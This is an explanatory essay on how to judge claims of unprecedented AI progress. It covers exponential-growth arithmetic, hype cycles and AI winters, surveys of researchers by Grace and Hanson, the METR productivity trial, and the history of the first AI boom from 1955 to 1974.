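# Hype cycles and overconfident forecasts of AI progress: how to judge claims of unprecedented progress

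## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

A claim of unprecedented progress is a claim that a recent period brought more progress in a field than any earlier period, or than all earlier periods combined. People who work in, fund or write about artificial intelligence (AI) have made such claims several times since the field began in the mid-1950s. Governments, investors and researchers base plans on these claims, and they have reasons to be cautious about both accepting and dismissing them. Enthusiasm for AI has collapsed twice after large promises failed, but experts have also predicted an end to advances in computing that then continued for decades.

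### Claims from 1998 to 2025

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the more careful versions of the claim. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, measured computer power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. By his reckoning, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that ran AI researchers' programs stayed near 1 MIPS because laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of stronger ones. The field therefore "marked time" for thirty years. After 1990, the power available to a single AI program roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec wrote that "Seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting". Machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country, and in 1996 a theorem-proving program had settled an algebra conjecture that mathematicians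 had been unable to settle for sixty years. Moravec measured the growth in hardware but gave only a list of examples to show what the programs could do.

Twenty years later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in Alphabet's *2017 Founders' Letter* that the new spring in AI was "the most significant development in computing in my lifetime". Despite its title, the letter dates from April 2018, when The Register covered it in *Google founder Sergey Brin promises to protect humanity from AI* (2018). The comparison is strong because Brin, born in 1973, had lived through the arrival of the personal computer and the web. He supported it with a roughly 200,000-fold gain in speed from the processors of Google's first year to its graphics chips at the time of the letter, and with a list of products that ranged from photo recognition to translation among more than a hundred languages.

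In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that the single most important thing to understand about AI was "how fast it is moving", in testimony quoted by Time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in November 2024 that "the rate of progress continues", and by January 2025 he was confident that his company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do the full range of human intellectual work). *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, makes a stronger claim about pace, describing "accelerating technical progress".

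### Four meanings

These people were not all making the same claim. A sentence like "AI has never made as much progress as it did last year" can mean that the level reached is a record, that the yearly gain is a record, that the gain is accelerating, or that a break with the trend has occurred. The rate of progress is how much a field gains per year, and acceleration is a rise in that rate on a stated scale. An invented series shows how far the meanings can come apart. Suppose that the best AI system scored as follows on some test over seven years:

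| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 20 | 32 | 40 | 52 | 61 | 70 | 83 |
| Gain on the year before | – | 12 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

In year 7 an enthusiast could truthfully announce a record score (83) and a record yearly gain (13 points). But progress is not accelerating, since the first three gains add up to 32 points and the last three to 31. The year 7 score also doesn't break with the earlier trend. The average gain before year 7 was 10 points a year, which would have led to a score of 80. The actual score is 3 points higher, or about four months of progress at the old rate.

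A discontinuity is a single advance well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. Its size is measured in years of progress at the old rate. If the test score had been rising by one point a year, the same 13-point gain would have put it twelve years ahead of that trend. The stronger claim, that a recent period brought more progress than all earlier periods combined, is also false for the scores in the table, which had already risen by 50 points before the record year.

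Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used, so the scale has to be stated. A quantity that doubles every year gains more points each year than the year before. Its growth therefore accelerates when measured in points, but its doubling time (the time it takes to double) stays at one year.

On this reading, Moravec was asserting a break with the past, and he was the only one of these speakers to give yearly figures, though they measured computing power. The Centre for Future Generations asserted acceleration. Altman's remark of November 2024, taken literally, describes a steady rate, and Amodei's describes a high speed without comparing it to any earlier one. Brin's sentence is the hardest to place because it ranks AI by significance rather than pace, and a very significant technology could still advance slowly. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022)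 collects several statements of that sort, including one that AI is more profound than electricity or fire.

A claim about the recent past often comes with a forecast, as Altman's did in January 2025, and the two need separate evidence. This habit is old. A New York Review of Books review published during Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer project described a prediction that leading American AI researchers had made 25 years earlier. They had said that machines' abilities would increase rapidly until, "in the visible future", they covered the whole range of problems that people think about.

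Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, asked about the amount of progress separately from its acceleration. In an ongoing survey he began in 2012, described in *AI Progress Estimate*, he asked people with about twenty years in an AI subfield how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time, and whether the pace had changed. He asked about each subfield as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight one can always draw a field's boundaries around its successes.

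Francesca Rossi said constraint reasoning had come 10% of the way, and that progress was slowing. Henry Kautz also said 10% for language, but thought progress had sped up noticeably in the previous five years. Aaron Dollar thought robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way but was speeding up. Hanson collected these guesses from a dozen or so people he happened to meet, the last in 2017, so they are poor evidence about AI today. They do show that how far a field has come and whether its progress is speeding up are separate questions.

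### Terms for publicity, funding and tests

Hype is expectations or publicity that run ahead of what a technology can do. A standard example is the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built in the late 1950s. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 1958 newspaper report that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. According to Toosi and colleagues, it had learned only to tell cards on the left from cards on the right, after fifty attempts.

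Because hype is a gap between two things, it can exist without progress being slow, and a burst of publicity does not show that progress is fast. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, made a related point in the mid-1980s in *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*. He remarked that AI had been much in the public eye for two or three years and that some of his audience might be surprised to learn it was thirty years old.

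The hype cycle is a proposed pattern in which expectations for a technology peak, collapse and partly recover. *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, placed AI at the peak, called the "Peak of Inflated Expectations". It gave the internet companies of the late 1990s as an example of an earlier technology that had passed that peak.

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after expectations are disappointed. Historians usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. The phrase was in use before the second. At a 1984 conference panel, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the computer scientist Drew McDermott described deep unease among the more experienced researchers during a commercial boom. He imagined that if funding collapsed, start-ups would fail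 and everyone would hurriedly rename their research projects. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks researchers use to score AI systems. One example is the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a collection of language tests on which the best systems had passed the measured human score by the time Mitchell wrote. She objects to the name because she thinks such tests cover only a narrow version of the ability they are named after, and a system can sometimes do well by exploiting statistical quirks in the questions.

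A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. If the invented test above has a maximum of 100, the best system in year 8 can gain at most 17 more points, however much it improves. Partly to avoid this limit, some researchers instead measure a system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

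### Terms for weighing evidence

Judging a new case by old ones requires a reference class, the set of past cases to which the new case is compared. The choice of reference class is not obvious. Robin Hanson and Mitchell agree that the recent boom resembles earlier ones, but they list different earlier booms. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson lists booms in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 1970s, and in the 1990s. Mitchell lists one in the 1960s and early 1970s and another in the 1980s.

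The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. If eight of ten past booms had ended in a collapse of funding, the base rate of collapse would be 80%. AI has had two or three booms, so any base rate drawn from its history alone will be rough.

Taking the outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases, while the inside view relies on the details of the case itself. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* gives the usual example of someone who looks at the details of a project and expects to finish in a month, when the record of such projects points to a year. The essay accepts the lesson as a correction for a known human bias, but questions whether the same reasoning tells us much about an event that may be unlike anything in the record.

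The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a hypothesis. It is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(evidence, if it is false)

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Hanson says people have pointed to impressive demonstrations in every AI boom. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a demonstration appears in 90% of periods when progress accelerates and 60% of periods when it does not. The ratio of these two rates is 1.5. Someone who had put the chance of acceleration at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, should then move to odds of 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. If demonstrations were equally common in both kinds of period, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

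Overoptimism and overconfidence are easy to confuse. AI forecasters are overoptimistic when they expect an advance earlier than it comes. They are overconfident when they state forecasts with more certainty than their accuracy warrants, whether they err early or late. Simon's 1960 claim that machines would within twenty years be able to do any work a man can do was both overoptimistic and overconfident. A contemporary who thought 1980 the most likely date, but saw a good chance that it would take until 2050 or later, would have been overoptimistic without being obviously overconfident.

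Forecasters can also be overconfident that progress will be slow. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers published many articles warning that computer chips would soon stop shrinking, but the shrinking then sped up. Forecasts for related technologies can miss in opposite directions. At the end of the 1990s, Moravec observed in *Rise of the Robots* that computers had exceeded early predictions while robotics had fallen far short of them. Mitchell calls the failed predictions in her history "overconfident", and her early examples were all too optimistic, so her word covers both too much confidence and too much optimism. One miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a forecaster who says "90%" should be wrong one time in ten.

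### Three views of the claim

Some people argue that the claim of unprecedented progress is nearly always true and therefore not very informative. If a field grows by a steady percentage, every year sets a new record for the amount gained, so a listener learns almost nothing from hearing about the latest one. This argument has no obvious leading proponent, but its premise, that steady exponential growth is normal, has defenders among writers on the history of technology. The Roots of Progress, a blog on that subject, describes a deliberately oversimplified economy in which research keeps getting harder, investment in research grows exponentially to compensate, and growth continues.

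Others see the claim as typical of a familiar kind of boom. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that the cycle of springs and winters was likely to continue. Hanson titled a 2016 essay *This AI boom will also bust*, and in the 2019 interview he asked what evidence there was that "now is different". He thought AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, was no more unusual than the larger advances of the previous seventy years of computing. Both wrote or spoke before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

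The third view is that measurements now support the claim. The Centre for Future Generations grants that AI companies have inflated valuations and that many firms pass off ordinary products as AI. But it argues that this boom differs from earlier technology bubbles because the systems have demonstrated their abilities in fields from protein folding to mathematics, and because the leading companies earn substantial revenue. Moravec's 1998 argument had a similar form, centred on a measured curve that he said had bent upwards.

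People who hold these views could agree on every number in a chart and still disagree about the claim. They disagree about which scale to measure progress on, and therefore about whether a record gain is notable. They also disagree about whether the present boom belongs in the same reference class as the earlier ones and, if it does, how much weight to give the earlier false alarms. A sudden rise in test scores may come from faster progress or from the way the tests work, and how likely each explanation is depends partly on how often technologies of any kind have jumped ahead of their trends. In Mitchell's account of AI winters, enthusiasm fades when progress stalls, but enthusiasm and progress may not have moved together. Another question is how accurate past forecasters were, both the skeptics and the optimists.

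## The view that the claim is nearly always true

Some people find little news in claims of unprecedented progress because, when a quantity keeps doubling, most of it is always recent. Such a claim can therefore be true even if growth hasn't sped up. This reasoning applies only to things that grow by a roughly steady percentage, and progress in AI may not be one of them.

### How much of everything is recent

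Let a field's yearly output grow steadily with doubling time D. The output could be papers, trained researchers or barrels of oil. If the growth has gone on for many doublings, the running total of everything produced so far also doubles every D years. T years ago, then, the total stood at 2^(−T/D) of its present size, and the rest has come since:

share of all output that falls in the last T years = 1 − 2^(−T/D)

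When T equals D, the share is one half. With any longer window it is more than half, so a speaker can truthfully say that the last T years brought more than all earlier history combined. The weaker claim that the latest gain is a record holds at any steady growth rate, because the gain in each window is 2^(T/D) times the gain in the one before, and that factor is above 1 even if output grows by only 1% a year.

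The table compares three imaginary fields, each 70 years old, which is about the age of AI. (The first column uses the formula, which assumes a longer history. A start only 70 years ago would add less than one percentage point.)

| Share of all output in the | Output doubles every 10 years | Output rises from zero by the same amount each year | Output is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| last 5 years | 29% | 14% | 7% |
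| last 10 years | 50% | 27% | 14% |
| last 20 years | 75% | 49% | 29% |

In the constant field, the share is T divided by the field's age, so the recent past outweighs the rest only if it covers more than half of the field's life. A listener can therefore learn from a true claim about the last ten or twenty years that this field is not like either of the two on the right. If growth has been steady, the listener also learns that D is shorter than T, unless they already knew that. The claim doesn't show that growth has sped up.

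The claim can stay true even after growth stops. If output doubled every five years until ten years ago and has been flat since, everything produced before the halt adds up to about 7.2 years of output at today's level (5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). The flat decade adds 10 more, so the last ten years still account for 58% of the total.

The formula works for levels as well as totals. The computing power that Moravec reported for AI programs doubled about four times between 1994 and 1998, so 94% of the 1998 level was added in those four years. If it had kept doubling every year, someone could have reported the same 94% in 2002 and again in 2006.

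### Oil and scientists

In a televised address, *The Energy Problem*, US president Jimmy Carter (1977) told Americans that people had used twice as much oil in the 1950s as in the 1940s, and that use had doubled again in the 1960s. In each of those decades, he said, "more oil was consumed than in all of man's previous history combined". The second claim follows almost directly from the first, though to many listeners it must have sounded like a separate and more alarming fact.

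Ganter uses a chessboard to show why in *The Power of Exponential Growth*, lecture notes based on a talk by the physicist Albert Bartlett. If the first square holds one dollar and each later square holds double the one before, the twentieth square holds $524,288 and the first nineteen hold $524,287 in total. Every square holds one dollar more than all the earlier squares combined, so exceeding their total doesn't set any square apart. Ganter adds that many people couldn't believe Carter's statement. They presumably pictured growth in equal steps, which the statement ruled out, so it was informative to them.

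Carter's speech also gives a growth rate too low to continue the pattern. Doubling every decade requires growth of about 7% a year, but he put the current growth in demand at about 5%, which means doubling in about 14 years. If consumption grew by 7% a year up to 1970 and by 5% afterwards, the 1970s would use about 12.9 times the amount used in 1970, compared with about 14.4 times in all the years before, so the claim would narrowly fail. It is therefore not true of every growing quantity over every period, and if speakers had stopped making it about decades, a listener could have inferred that growth had slowed.

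Along with his claim, Carter forecast that world oil production would reach a ceiling sometime in the 1980s, which proved wrong. The world was then using about 60 million barrels a day and now uses around 100 million. His arithmetic about the past was sound, but it did not support his estimate of how much oil remained.

The best-known example from research itself comes from Derek de Solla Price, a historian who founded the quantitative study of science. He remarked on the first page of a 1963 book, reissued in 1986 as *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. The quotation site Today in Science History records his companion remark that a young scientist starting out can expect 80 to 90 percent of all scientific work to be done within his or her lifetime.

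Both follow from the formula if T is the length of a scientist's adult life. Gastfriend checked the first one half a century later in *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*. He counted doctorates from five countries since 1900, extrapolating to fill gaps in the older figures, and assumed that scientists graduate at 27 and die at 80. By that count, 90% were alive. He also found that the number of scientists, which had doubled about every 15 years when Price wrote, had since doubled about every 18. With T set to 53 years, the formula gives 91% at the faster rate and 87% at the slower one, so the remark stayed within Price's range even though growth slowed noticeably.

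Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, still repeat the claim with the same 80 to 90 percent. The figure reflects the growth rate of science and the length of a human life, so it would have been just as true in 1800 if science had been growing at the same pace then. A reader who meets the claim for the first time may well take it as a description of an extraordinary present.

Price did not think the growth could last. He calculated that if it did, there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog in less than a century. A claim that is true because of exponential growth must eventually become false. But it can stay true well after growth begins to slow, as the oil and flat-decade cases show, so it is a late and insensitive sign of a slowdown.

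### Whether progress is the kind of thing that doubles

The argument so far concerns barrels, people and papers. To extend it to progress, we have to assume that progress also grows by a steady percentage, and a defender of the claim can dispute that assumption.

Gastfriend considers two reasons why a count of papers might exaggerate progress. The first is that standards may have fallen. If two thirds of the findings published in 1900 could be replicated and only one third of today's can, quality has halved. He estimates that the number of papers doubled about seven times over the twentieth century, so the halving would cancel one doubling and leave six. The doubling time would then rise from about 14 years to about 17, and the claim would still hold over a slightly longer window. The second reason, that discoveries may be getting harder to make, is more damaging to the claim. If difficulty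 rises as fast as effort, a field can double its staff every 15 years and still make discoveries at a constant rate. The last column of the table would then apply, and a statement that the last ten years brought more discoveries than the previous sixty would be startling. Gastfriend thinks that advances in one science offset much of the difficulty by making work in others easier, but he doesn't measure the effect.

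"Nearly always true" fairly describes claims about what goes into AI, such as computing power, money and papers, as long as those keep growing by steady percentages. It is less obviously fair for claims about what AI systems can do, because a score on a test with a maximum of 100 cannot keep doubling.

People who make the claim seldom name a scale. Someone who says that AI advanced more in two years than in the previous fifty could mean computing power, in which case the statement is almost automatically true. They could also mean some sense of how useful the systems are, in which case it might be a real observation, but one that nobody else can check. A listener who can't tell which was meant should give the statement about as much weight as the computing power version deserves, rather than charitably assuming the other.

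### What researchers say about their own careers

Another way to find out whether progress has sped up is to ask researchers. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their careers. Of those who answered, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first.

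Sources disagree about what these respondents were judging. Grace and colleagues describe the question as being about machine learning as a whole and conclude that researchers believe the field has accelerated. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) describes the same 67% as a judgement about each respondent's own subfield. The questionnaire supports the second description, because it asked people which area they had worked in longest, and for how long, before asking about progress in "this area". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a later paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues from the same project, also describes the question as being about the respondent's own area and reports the 2016 result alongside later ones. The 67% is best read as a collection of reports on subfields, though many respondents gave "machine learning" or "deep learning"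 as their area.

The median career in the 2016 survey was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing about 2013 to 2016 with about 2010 to 2013, and had no way to compare either period with the 1980s. Growth at a constant percentage rate would also make the majority answer, "the second half," correct for someone who thinks in absolute amounts. The second half of a six-year career would contain 23% more of a field's output than the first half if output doubled every ten years, and 2.8 times as much if it doubled every two years.

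Two other factors could bias answers in the same direction. Researchers whose area had stalled were less likely to be publishing at a top conference in 2015, so the survey would have missed some of the people with reason to say "the first half". Newcomers also spend the first years of their careers learning to follow the field, which may make them underestimate how much progress happened in those years. How much either factor matters is unknown.

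Grace and colleagues put the question again in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023:

| Survey | Second half faster | First half faster | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% | 23% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% | 23% |

Between the last two surveys, ChatGPT came out and the researchers' combined forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. But the share who said that progress in their own area had sped up rose by only four points and stayed below the 2016 figure of 67%. Some of the movement is probably noise. In 2016 only 111 people answered the companion question on how far their area had come. If about as many answered this one, the 67% has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way.

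Grace and colleagues take the three results to suggest that AI progress accelerated over respondents' careers. This is reasonable if respondents were thinking in percentages, but the question didn't require that. The flat results also don't show that acceleration stopped after 2016. Each group compared its own later years with its own earlier ones, so a field that kept speeding up could yield 60% every time.

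### Newcomers and veterans

The companion question, much like Hanson's, asked how far the area had come towards human-level ability since the respondent started in it. AI Impacts turned the answers into dates. It divided the years worked by the fraction covered, which gives the length of the whole journey at a constant pace, and then subtracted the years already spent. The median wait, counted from 2020, depended heavily on who was answering:

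| Years in the field | Respondents | Median implied wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 or more | 8 | 142 years |

The eight veterans also belong to the group of 38, and eight people are too few to support much, but the gap is large. For example, someone five years into a field who says it has come 15% of the way gets an implied wait of 24 years, while someone twenty years in who says 12% gets about 143. So the newcomers seem to have credited their few years with roughly as much progress as the veterans saw in twenty.

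AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, or that less experienced researchers may overrate what they have seen. Another possibility is that many people answer "a tenth or so" whatever period they are asked about, which would create the pattern regardless of how AI had progressed.

Steady exponential growth explains part of the gap. If an area's level doubles every ten years and has three doublings to go, the true wait is 30 years. A newcomer with five years in the area has seen it cover 4% of the distance, which the method converts to a wait of 119 years. A veteran with twenty years has seen it cover 10%, which becomes 187 years. Both reported accurately, but both figures are far too long, and the veteran's is over 50% longer than the newcomer's. In the survey, however, the veterans' wait was nearly six times the newcomers', so steady growth at this pace can't explain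 the whole gap.

### Hanson's veterans

Hanson put the question only to veterans in his informal survey, starting with himself in 2012. At a conference on probabilistic reasoning in AI, his old specialty, he judged that the field had come 5 to 10% of the way in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years, he would have said progress had slowed, since the field's most important book dated from 1988. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Later that year, Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for reasoning by analogy and Murray Shanahan estimated 10% for knowledge representation. Neither had noticed any acceleration.

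The answers became more varied after that. In 2014 one respondent reported acceleration and another deceleration. In July 2015 David Kelley, who worked on the analysis of large data sets, saw acceleration "only in last 2-3 years". In 2016 Jeff Legault placed the acceleration in robotics in the last five years, as Kautz did for language. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a summary written while the survey was under way, still states that only one person observed acceleration, but the table beneath it now lists four. In AI Impacts' later count, four respondents said progress had become faster, three said its pace was unchanged, two said it had become slower, and six gave no answer on this point.

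Hanson asked different people in different subfields each year, so the list does not show anyone changing their mind. He also asked them in conversation, often at talks. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, wondered whether he somehow inspired modesty or agreement, since the answers resembled his own. I would still not dismiss the later answers, because the three people who dated the change all placed it between about 2011 and 2013, even though they worked in different fields and were answering someone who had reported no acceleration himself.

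From figures like 5% in twenty years, Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries". AI Impacts later put the median of his sample at 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% given in 2012 implies 400 years in total, and subtracting the 20 years it covered and the 8 years from 2012 to 2020 gives the same 372.

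The figure of 372 years depends heavily on the condition "at current rates". Suppose that the computing power available to researchers grew a thousandfold during the twenty years the veterans were describing, doubling every two years. Continuing at the same rate for 372 years would then mean another thousandfold increase every twenty years, or a factor of about 10^56 in all, which nobody expects. If growth in computing power drives progress, it makes more sense to measure the distance in doublings, and the remaining distance then takes far less time than the fraction covered suggests.

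Later answers to the same kind of question have also moved away from Hanson's. The 2016 survey implied a median wait of 40 years, and Grace and colleagues report a median of 19 years in 2023. Most of these respondents were not veterans, so part of the difference from Hanson's 372 years comes from whom he asked. But the individual estimates also look less accurate now. Kautz's estimate of 10% in twenty years for language is hard to reconcile with the chatbots of the following decade, which translate, summarise and answer open questions on almost any subject. Hanson's forecast of centuries can't be disproved until they have passed, but it assumes a constant rate of progress, which was in doubt among his own respondents by 2016.

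### Inflated words and mistaken impressions

Researchers now use more promotional language, which makes their testimony harder to use. Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte (2015, BMJ) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for 25 positive words. The share of abstracts containing at least one rose from about 2% in the late 1970s to 17.5% in 2014, and "unprecedented" was among the words that rose most steeply. They found no similar rise in neutral words, or in positive words in books. Millar and colleagues (2022) found a similar increase in promotional adjectives in the abstracts of successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health.

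These counts come from medicine and biology, so they don't measure exaggeration in AI. But they show that the language of a whole research literature can become much more enthusiastic over a few decades, and it would be hard to argue that findings became nearly nine times as remarkable in that time. Where researchers compete for attention and money, they come to use "unprecedented" more to attract readers than to describe their results.

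Sincere impressions can also be wrong. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%. They had actually taken 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed.

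In February 2026, METR's follow-up study reported estimates that now leaned towards a speed-up, with ranges that still included no effect. METR did not trust these estimates because many developers had become unwilling to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help. METR thought it likely that the tools helped more than they had a year earlier. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what AI tools do now, but it remains good evidence about self-assessment. People doing familiar work got the direction of the change wrong when asked about tasks they had just finished, and researchers who compare two halves of a career have much less to go on.

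### What would make a claim informative

Testimony is still useful, most of all when people are asked the same question repeatedly and could answer no. Hanson's respondents could say their fields were slowing down, and did, so the cluster of dates around 2012 deserves some attention. The career question partly meets this standard. Respondents could choose the first half, as between 10 and 18% did, and the three rounds make a short series. The question would be more useful if it asked about percentage improvement. For example, it could ask, "Did the best systems in your area improve by a larger percentage in the last three years than in the three years before?" The wording is clumsy, but steady growth would no longer push people towards a yes.

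The formula implies that anyone making the claim should name a metric and a period shorter than that metric's known doubling time. If a quantity has long doubled every ten years, saying that the last ten years brought as much as all earlier history tells the listener nothing new. Saying the same of the last five years is informative, because steady growth would have put only 29% of the total in those years. To reach half, output must have risen more than sixfold since the five years began, doubling in a little under two years instead of ten. If that claim is true, growth has accelerated, and a sceptic can check it against the record.

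Few of the statements quoted in the previous section would pass. Moravec's comes closest. The growth he reported for general computers before 1990 works out at a doubling about every 22 months, so a yearly doubling after that was news, at least about hardware.

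## The view that the claim belongs to a familiar boom

Moravec's claim comes close to passing that test, but people who hold a second view could accept it without changing their minds. Robin Hanson, Melanie Mitchell and, decades before either, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus all accepted that AI programs had done new and surprising things, but argued that this happens in every boom. Each time, researchers and journalists took these advances for the start of something much larger, which then failed to arrive. On this view, a claim of unprecedented progress is mainly a sign that another boom is under way.

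### Hanson's recurring booms

Hanson had joined one of these booms himself. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he recalls that around 1983 an article by the AI researcher Doug Lenat, and another on hypertext, persuaded him to leave a physics doctorate in Chicago for an AI job at Lockheed. By about 1986 he was disillusioned enough to write a parable in which a prospector shows up with a gold nugget and the king pays for a research centre. Its staff take bulldozers to a field near the freeway, find nothing, and end up putting polished gold bars in demonstration hills within sight of the castle. Eventually the king stops the funding. Hanson added a postscript saying that the hills really did contain gold, so even in satire he didn't treat a bust as proof that the goal was out of reach.

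Robin Hanson has since come to think that such booms have arrived "every few decades for centuries". In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he lists booms in the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s and 1990s, and the 2010s, plus a burst of worry in the 1820s that machines would take all the jobs. He puts the interval at roughly 30 years, though the gaps between the booms he lists average about 25. He also thought the 2010s boom was past its peak, but the later rush of money into language models contradicted this.

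People who say this time is different usually point to cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data. Hanson replies that all three were also present in most of the earlier booms. If so, their presence alone is very weak evidence, and anyone who relies on them has to show that the improvements are unusually large by past standards.

Hanson's explanation of why booms disappoint depends on how much machines must improve to take over different jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ability required ranges over twenty powers of ten from the easiest job to the hardest, with an equal share of jobs at each power. If machines improve tenfold every five years, they take over 5% of jobs in each five-year period. A thousandfold improvement over fifteen years would be impressive, but it would displace 15% of workers, the same share as in the previous fifteen years. This result depends on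 jobs being evenly spread, which Hanson assumes rather than measures. If a large share of jobs falls within one power of ten, the same steady progress will displace nearly all of those workers within five years.

Frey and Osborne estimated in 2013 that computers put 47% of US employment at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. In his 2016 essay, Hanson answered that even if self-driving vehicles replaced most drivers within a few decades, the job losses would fit the historical record of automation. A clear break from that record would require similar losses in ten more occupations of that size over the same period. This is a fair test of an economic revolution, but it is slow to reveal technical progress, since firms may take years to reorganise around a machine that already works.

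### The first boom, 1955 to 1974

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study the subject for two months at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They also expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one of the main problems in a single summer. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh calls the name an intellectual brand that its inventors created to win this funding.

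Early results seemed to justify the confidence. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. Chauvet's *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) reports that the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on logic, and that its supporters thought one of its proofs more elegant than the one in the book.

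In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music of real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. By 1960 Simon expected machines to be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years. He thought more of the workforce would then be "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers" and less of it scientists and executives.

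A rival group of researchers built machines that learned from examples. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was the machine behind the US Navy's talk of a conscious computer. It took its input from a 400-pixel camera and had 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to *Between the Booms*, another Haigh column, published in Communications of the ACM. In a 1957 report, Rosenblatt expected such devices eventually to translate languages, form concepts and collate military intelligence.

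In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical account of what a perceptron with one layer of weights cannot do. In the smallest case, it cannot fire only when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Each weight alone would have to exceed the threshold, but their sum must not. This is possible only if the threshold is negative, and then the perceptron also fires when both inputs are off. Adding layers removes the problem, but researchers had no widely known way to train them until a paper on back-propagation appeared in *Nature* in 1986.

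Machine translation went through its own boom and bust. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating some sixty Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and the project's leader thought that practical translation might be three to five years away. The US government spent about $20 million on the problem over the next decade. Its sponsors (the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA) then set up a panel, ALPAC, which reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. American funding largely stopped after the report.

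Funding for AI proper lasted a few years longer. The main American sponsor was the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. According to Techopedia, one grant to MIT in 1963 was worth $2.2 million. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military use, and grants came with more conditions.

In Britain that year, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council and found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in Wilson, 2025, *NLP Meets the World*). Lighthill approved of work on industrial automation and on the brain, but opposed funding the ambitious attempt to join the two in a science of machine intelligence. However, Haigh writes that the Council had commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald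 Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the main British centre. The report's conclusion is therefore weaker evidence about the state of AI in 1973 than later histories suggest.

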